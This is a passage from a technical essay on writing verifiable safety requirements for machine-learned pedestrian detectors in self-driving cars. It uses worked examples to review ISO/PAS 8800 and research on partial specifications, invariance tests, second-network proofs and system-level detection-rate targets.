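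In December 2024 ISO published a further document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which is mainly about machine learning. According to its introduction, it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would make the remaining risk acceptably low, because the uses of AI are too varied and the technology is changing too fast. Each project must therefore make its own argument, supported by evidence, that its AI is safe.

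The document gives guidance on what to include in that argument. It has chapters on deriving safety requirements for AI, testing, analysing failures and monitoring cars in use. One chapter covers the requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance of a dataset, much as Delseny and colleagues proposed. An annex examines where ISO 26262 needs adapting for machine learning, and the 2024 draft lists that standard's parts on system and software development.

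Engineers following ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 use several kinds of evidence to justify the gap in the V-model. This doesn't restore the missing link, and the quality of the result depends on the strength of that evidence. ISO 21448 became due for revision in October 2025, and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026.

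## What can be specified about a learned detector?

Carmakers can't define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, but they can write partial specifications, which are requirements that every correct pedestrian detector meets. According to Salay and Czarnecki, engineers can check training data against these requirements, choose a type of network that suits them, penalise violations during training, test the finished network, and watch for violations while the car is driving.

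Most of these requirements still depend on a concept that nobody has defined in terms of pixels, so the concept has to come from another source, such as human judgement, a second trained network or a simulator. A requirement's usefulness depends largely on how reliable that source is.

### A specification that permits a miss

Salay and Czarnecki write F(I) for a classifier's answer to image I. A sufficient condition S and a necessary condition N then give two requirements:

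- If S(I) is true, then F(I) = yes.
- If F(I) = yes, then N(I) is true.

Their sufficient condition describes a standing figure with all its limbs, a torso and a head, and their necessary condition is a height below 8 feet. Suppose that people judge whether three images meet these conditions:

| Image | Sufficient condition | Necessary condition | Required answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman standing at the kerb in full view | Met | Met | Yes |
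| Lamp-post 12 feet tall | Not met | Not met | No |
| Man in a wheelchair with one arm, his head hidden by a sign | Not met | Met | Either |

A classifier that outputs "no" for the third image meets both requirements, but the car doesn't brake for the man. Engineers could add a sufficient condition for wheelchair users, but they would also need ones for people who are lying down, bending over or carrying a child.

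The two conditions can also contradict each other. A 9-foot statue of a standing man meets the sufficient condition but fails the necessary one, so the classifier must answer both "yes" and "no". Salay and Czarnecki claim only that each condition is right "with high likelihood", but a formal specification does not allow such exceptions. One would have to add "less than 8 feet tall" to the sufficient condition as well.

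Both requirements still use words such as "leg", so they face the same regress of part words. Salay and Czarnecki suggest writing the specification as a deformable part model, because people can inspect its parts and a program can compare them with pixels. However, training sets the filters that recognise those parts, so the specification would contain a learned definition of a leg.

### Changes that should not matter

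Another kind of requirement compares a classifier's answers to two versions of an image. If a change g should not affect the answer, the requirement is

F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I.

Salay and Czarnecki call g, a change to the picture, an invariant if it should leave the detector's answer the same. Their example is moving the picture one pixel to the right. If a detector draws boxes, the box should move the same distance and direction as the scene, so when the scene moves ten pixels to the right, the box should too. They call this kind of change an equivariant.

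A test of invariance doesn't need labeled images, because it only compares a classifier's answers on an original picture and an altered copy. But a classifier that always answers "no" passes every such test. One that misses a man in a wheelchair in both the original picture and a shifted copy also passes.

Taken literally, the requirement about shifting is also too strong. Suppose a picture is 640 pixels wide, and each shift moves it one pixel to the right and fills the empty column with black. After 640 shifts, the whole picture is black. If no shift may change the answer, the classifier must give every picture the same answer as the black one. The requirement can therefore apply only while the pedestrian is in the picture, and checking that requires knowing where the pedestrian is.

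### How much noise can people tolerate?

Hu, Salay and colleagues, in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (2020), propose to set such limits by studying human vision. If a change to an image doesn't affect what people recognise in it, it shouldn't affect the detector either. For random noise of strength θ, the requirement is

F(noise(I, θ)) = F(I) for every θ that people tolerate.

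Hu and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to a photograph and used a formula based on research into human vision to estimate when people would notice. For one street photograph, the estimated limit was a variance of 0.067. They then tested YOLOv4, then among the best detectors, on the same photograph with a noise variance of only 0.001. It mislabeled a sign as a traffic light and detected a car that it had missed in the original.

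Under the requirement, both changes are failures, even though finding the car was an improvement. Similarly, the detector would have to give the same result for a pedestrian at every noise level up to the limit as it did in the clean photograph, even if it had missed her there.

The limit looks doubtful. Hu and colleagues don't state the scale of the pixel values, but image software often uses 0 to 1. On that scale, a variance of 0.067 means a typical change of about 0.26 per pixel, or 66 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which people would easily see. Either they used a different scale or the formula is poor at predicting what people can see. The noise that confused YOLOv4 would be about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, so YOLOv4's failure is more convincing than the limit.

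Hu and colleagues treat invisible changes separately from visible ones that leave an object recognisable, such as rain. An invisible change can't affect what people recognise, but each kind of visible change needs its own supporting evidence. Their requirements don't yet cover changes of clothing, such as a pedestrian swapping a dark coat for a pale one, because the researchers have no formula for these. They also leave shadows that cover part of an object for future work.

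### Changing the colour of a coat

To change only the coat in a photograph, a program has to know which pixels belong to it. Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2023), in *Deeper Notions of Correctness in Image-Based DNNs*, use a trained network to find them. If R is the set of pixels that the network assigns to the coat, the requirement is

F(recolour(I, R, c)) = F(I) for every permitted colour c.

The program mixes the new colour into only the pixels in R. In the row of pixels 184 176 168 60 48 56 172 180, the values 60, 48 and 56 belong to a dark coat. Mixing 30% of their old brightness with 70% of a pale grey of 220 changes them to about 172, 168 and 171. The largest step between neighbours drops from 116 to 8. A rule that outputs "pedestrian" when this step exceeds 30 would therefore change its output, which violates the requirement. Someone looking at the whole photograph would probably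 still see the person's head and legs.

Toledo and colleagues tested a network that classifies faces as male or female. They required that its answer stay the same when skin or hair colour changed within set limits. Search programs started from 8,417 photographs and found violations for 437 (5.19%) by changing the skin colour and for 502 (5.97%) by changing the hair colour. The true figures may be higher, because the searches could find violations but could not prove that a photograph had none.

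Generating the requirements took less than 30 minutes. Marking the regions by hand can take 90 minutes per photograph, which would come to about 12,600 hours.

The saving depends on trusting the network that finds the regions. If it mistakes a rucksack for a coat, a test may report a failure that has nothing to do with coats. A proof based on the same mistake would be worse, because engineers would believe that it covered the coat when it guaranteed only that the rucksack's colour doesn't matter. Toledo and colleagues also want requirements about changes in a person's pose or position on the pavement, but so far they have tested only changes of colour.

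### A second network for the situation

Some requirements apply only in certain situations. For example, a car should never steer sharply left when the road bends sharply right. The steering angle is one of the program's outputs, so the steering half of the requirement is easy to formalise. But nobody can define in terms of pixels which images show a road that bends right. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), Cheng and colleagues therefore train a second network to recognise the bend.

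They studied a network developed by Audi that takes a camera image and chooses the next point for the car to steer towards. Near its end, the network has reduced the image to a much smaller list of numbers, v. The second network, c, reads the same numbers and answers whether the road bends right. The statement to prove is

for every v in V, if c(v) = yes, then the output calculated from v is safe.

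V is a set of values that includes all those the training images produce. The proof covers only the last few layers of the network, so it avoids the millions of pixels in the image. A monitor in the car warns if the values ever fall outside V, because the proof doesn't apply there.

The same method could be used for pedestrians. Suppose one network reduces each image to two numbers between 0 and 1, v₁ and v₂, and suggests a speed of 50 − 40v₁ − 20v₂ km/h. A second network reports a pedestrian if v₁ + v₂ is at least 1. When it does, the suggested speed is at most 30 km/h, reached when v₁ = 0 and v₂ = 1, so the requirement is proved for every combination of values. But if a man lying in the road gives v₁ = v₂ = 0.2, the second network fails to report him, and the first suggests 38 km/h without violating the requirement.

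Cheng and colleagues proved that Audi's network never outputs steering far to the left when the second network classifies the road as bending right, as long as the numbers stay within V. They could not prove that it never outputs steering straight ahead in a bend, and they suspect the network itself is the cause. Their images came from one section of a German motorway.

Other conditions were harder to recognise. A second network trained to report traffic in neighbouring lanes did little better than chance. The researchers explain that a network tends to discard information that isn't needed for its output, so the last layers may no longer show whether other cars were there.

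A pedestrian detector would have the opposite problem. Its last layers contain information about pedestrians, but a second network that took those layers' outputs as input would probably miss many of the people the detector misses. Proving that the two networks agree would therefore be little evidence that either is right.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect second network gives only a statistical guarantee. If 10% of images show a pedestrian and the second network misses 5% of these, the proof leaves out only 0.5% of all images that should be covered, but these make up one in every 20 images with a pedestrian.

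### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model answers questions about images, so engineers no longer need to train a separate network for every condition. They could ask it whether a road bends right or whether a man is standing in front of a van. They could then require the detector to report a person whenever the model answers that somebody is in the road. SAM 3, a 2025 system that outlines whatever a phrase describes, could find coats for the colour test.

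This makes many more requirements practical to test, including those about how objects are related. But the model is also trained and has no complete definition of its concepts, and some small models of this kind overlook even nearby pedestrians. If the model and the detector miss the same pedestrian, the test does not reveal the error.

Disagreements between two systems are still useful, because people can inspect the images they disagree on and decide which system was wrong. If they disagree on 200 of 100,000 images, checking those 200 is much less work than labelling the whole collection, although it won't reveal the errors that both systems make. The question also has to be precise enough for people to settle the disagreement. "Is anyone in the road?" has no obvious answer if a child has one foot on the kerb.

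### Requirements on simulated scenes

Since a simulator starts from a list of what the scene contains, Girard-Satabin and colleagues can state exactly what a perception program should recover from the image. If s is the list, g(s) is the simulated image and p is the perception program, the requirement is

‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε for every scene s.

The left-hand side measures how far the program's description is from the true scene, and ε is the permitted error. A separate program decides how to drive from this description. If traffic rules changed, engineers would have to re-verify only the second program.

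Suppose a pedestrian is 3 metres to the left and 15 metres ahead, and the perception program estimates that she is 2.8 metres to the left and 15.3 metres ahead. The error is √(0.2² + 0.3²), or about 0.36 metres, which is within a limit of 0.5 metres.

Suppose she is completely hidden behind a van, in one of two places 2 metres apart. Both scenes produce the same image, so the program gives the same position for both. That position must be at least 1 metre from one of the places, so no program can meet the limit in both scenes. Girard-Satabin and colleagues allow engineers to ask only for the information that matters, but a hidden pedestrian's position may matter a great deal. The requirement would have to cover only visible pedestrians.

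Girard-Satabin and colleagues designed a toy test in which white pixels on a black background represent obstacles. The network must signal a change of direction if an obstacle appears in the bottom half of the picture. Even at 9 by 9 pixels, there are 2^81 possible pictures, or about 2.4 × 10^24, so a proof would cover far more cases than anyone could test.

Their paper's abstract reports such a proof, but the experiments section postpones the results to a later version. The toy problem is also unusually easy to specify, because "a white pixel in the bottom half" is already a complete definition. A realistic test would require translating a simulator into logical formulas, and Girard-Satabin and colleagues had not yet developed a way to do this.

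### Specifying the whole car

Seshia and colleagues propose specifying what the whole car must do, instead of what its perception program must do. In their example, the car must keep a minimum distance from any object while it is moving. This rule doesn't depend on the object's class, so it applies equally to a child and a dustbin.

This is often enough to prevent collisions. But Salay and Czarnecki point out that if the car can't avoid hitting one of two obstacles, it needs to identify which one is a pedestrian. The class also matters in ordinary driving, where a car may have to pass within half a metre of parked vehicles in a narrow street but should leave more room for a person. To follow a rule that sets a larger distance for people, the car has to recognise them.

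A requirement on the whole car can still help engineers to decide how accurate its perception must be. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, calculate how large an error a car's controller can tolerate. If z* is the true value of what the car is trying to measure, their limit has the form

‖z − (Az* + b)‖ ≤ r,

where z is the network's estimate. The numbers in A and b describe the network's usual bias, which Hsieh and colleagues learn from examples. They then calculate a radius r small enough that no estimate within it makes the controller break the safety requirement.

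Suppose a car needs 16 metres to stop and brakes when it estimates that a pedestrian is less than 20 metres away. If the estimates are right on average, the controller can tolerate an overestimate of almost 4 metres when the pedestrian is 16 metres away. If the network overestimates distances by 10% on average, its average estimate at that distance is 17.6 metres, and the controller can tolerate less than 2.4 metres of further overestimation.

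Hsieh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that had to stay in its lane. They divided the car's possible positions and directions into up to 160 regions and calculated a limit on the network's estimates for each. Software then checked that the controller met the safety requirement whenever the estimates stayed within these limits. In several of the smallest regions, more than 90% of the network's actual estimates were within the limits.

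The match was much worse near the centre of the lane. Hsieh and colleagues had required that the car never drift further from its ideal course. This requirement leaves almost no room for error when the car is already on course. They consider these failures less of a problem because the car is in the middle of its lane. A simulated robot driving between rows of crops showed a similar pattern.

The percentages don't give the probability of safe driving, because the researchers sampled positions and conditions evenly, and cars on a real road don't encounter them evenly. The method also needs a true value to compare with the estimate. A simulator can calculate a car's position in its lane, but on a real street somebody has to establish that a pedestrian is there before measuring the distance. If the detector misses the pedestrian, there is no estimate to compare with the limit.

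### From a safe car to a detection rate

*Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a thesis chapter adapted from papers by Badithela, Wongpiromsarn, Murray and others, deals with missed pedestrians directly. In its main example, a car approaches a crossing. It must stop just before the crossing if a pedestrian is waiting, and must not stop otherwise. The first half of the requirement is

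always: if a pedestrian is waiting and the car is in the last cell before the crossing, its speed is 0.

A cell is a short section of road, about a metre long in the chapter's experiments. Even this simple rule can fail if the model lets a fast car cover several cells in one step, because the car could jump over the last cell and drive through the crossing without breaking the rule.

The two halves of the requirement also conflict, because a detector set to miss fewer pedestrians will make the car stop more often when nobody is there. Badithela and colleagues therefore warn that finding as many pedestrians as possible doesn't always make the whole system safer.

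They calculate the detection rate that a car needs in three steps:

1. They choose a target for the probability P that the car behaves correctly when a pedestrian is waiting. At a distance of d units from the crossing, for d between 1 and 10, they require P ≥ 0.99(1 − 0.1d).
2. By simulating detection errors, they find that a detection rate T of at least 0.6 guarantees P ≥ 1.58T − 0.622.
3. The guarantee reaches the target if 1.58T − 0.622 ≥ 0.99(1 − 0.1d), which gives T ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d.

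At 2 units from the crossing, the detector must find about 89% of pedestrians, and at 5 units about 71%. Engineers can check these figures without knowing how the detector works.

The target is very lenient, though. At 5 units, it requires correct behaviour only 49.5% of the time, and at 10 units it requires nothing. The formula could not guarantee a target of 99% at every distance, because even a perfect detector, with T = 1, gives only 95.8%. That figure is below 99% partly because the formula is a straight line drawn below the simulated results, so the car may do better than the formula guarantees.

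Badithela and colleagues also tested a detector that uses laser measurements on nuScenes, a collection of real street scenes. The table shows its results for people at different distances. A person who appears in several scans is counted once in each.

| Distance | People | Detected as pedestrians | Mistaken for other objects | Not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 m | 2,907 | 1,849 (64%) | 56 | 1,002 |
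| 11–20 m | 8,222 | 5,443 (66%) | 45 | 2,734 |
| 21–30 m | 6,887 | 4,290 (62%) | 191 | 2,406 |
| 31–40 m | 5,484 | 3,302 (60%) | 358 | 1,824 |

If one unit is a metre and the detection rate is 64% throughout the first 10 metres, this detector meets even the lenient target only when the car is more than about 6 metres from the crossing. Badithela and colleagues call the resulting guarantees still relatively low, because such systems often need a failure probability between one in a million and one in a billion.

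They point out that the best systems combine several sensors and track people over time. This should help, although a parked van that hides someone in one scan will often still hide them in the next.

The detection rate also depends on what counts as a success. A car may only need to know whether there are pedestrians ahead, not how many. So Badithela and colleagues also counted a scan as correct if the detector identified which types of object were present at a given distance. When people were the only objects within 10 metres, this gave a success rate of 72%. However, a scan could count as correct even if the detector found someone behind the car but missed someone in front of it. When they divided the area into patches about as wide as a car and scored each patch separately, the rate fell to 65%.
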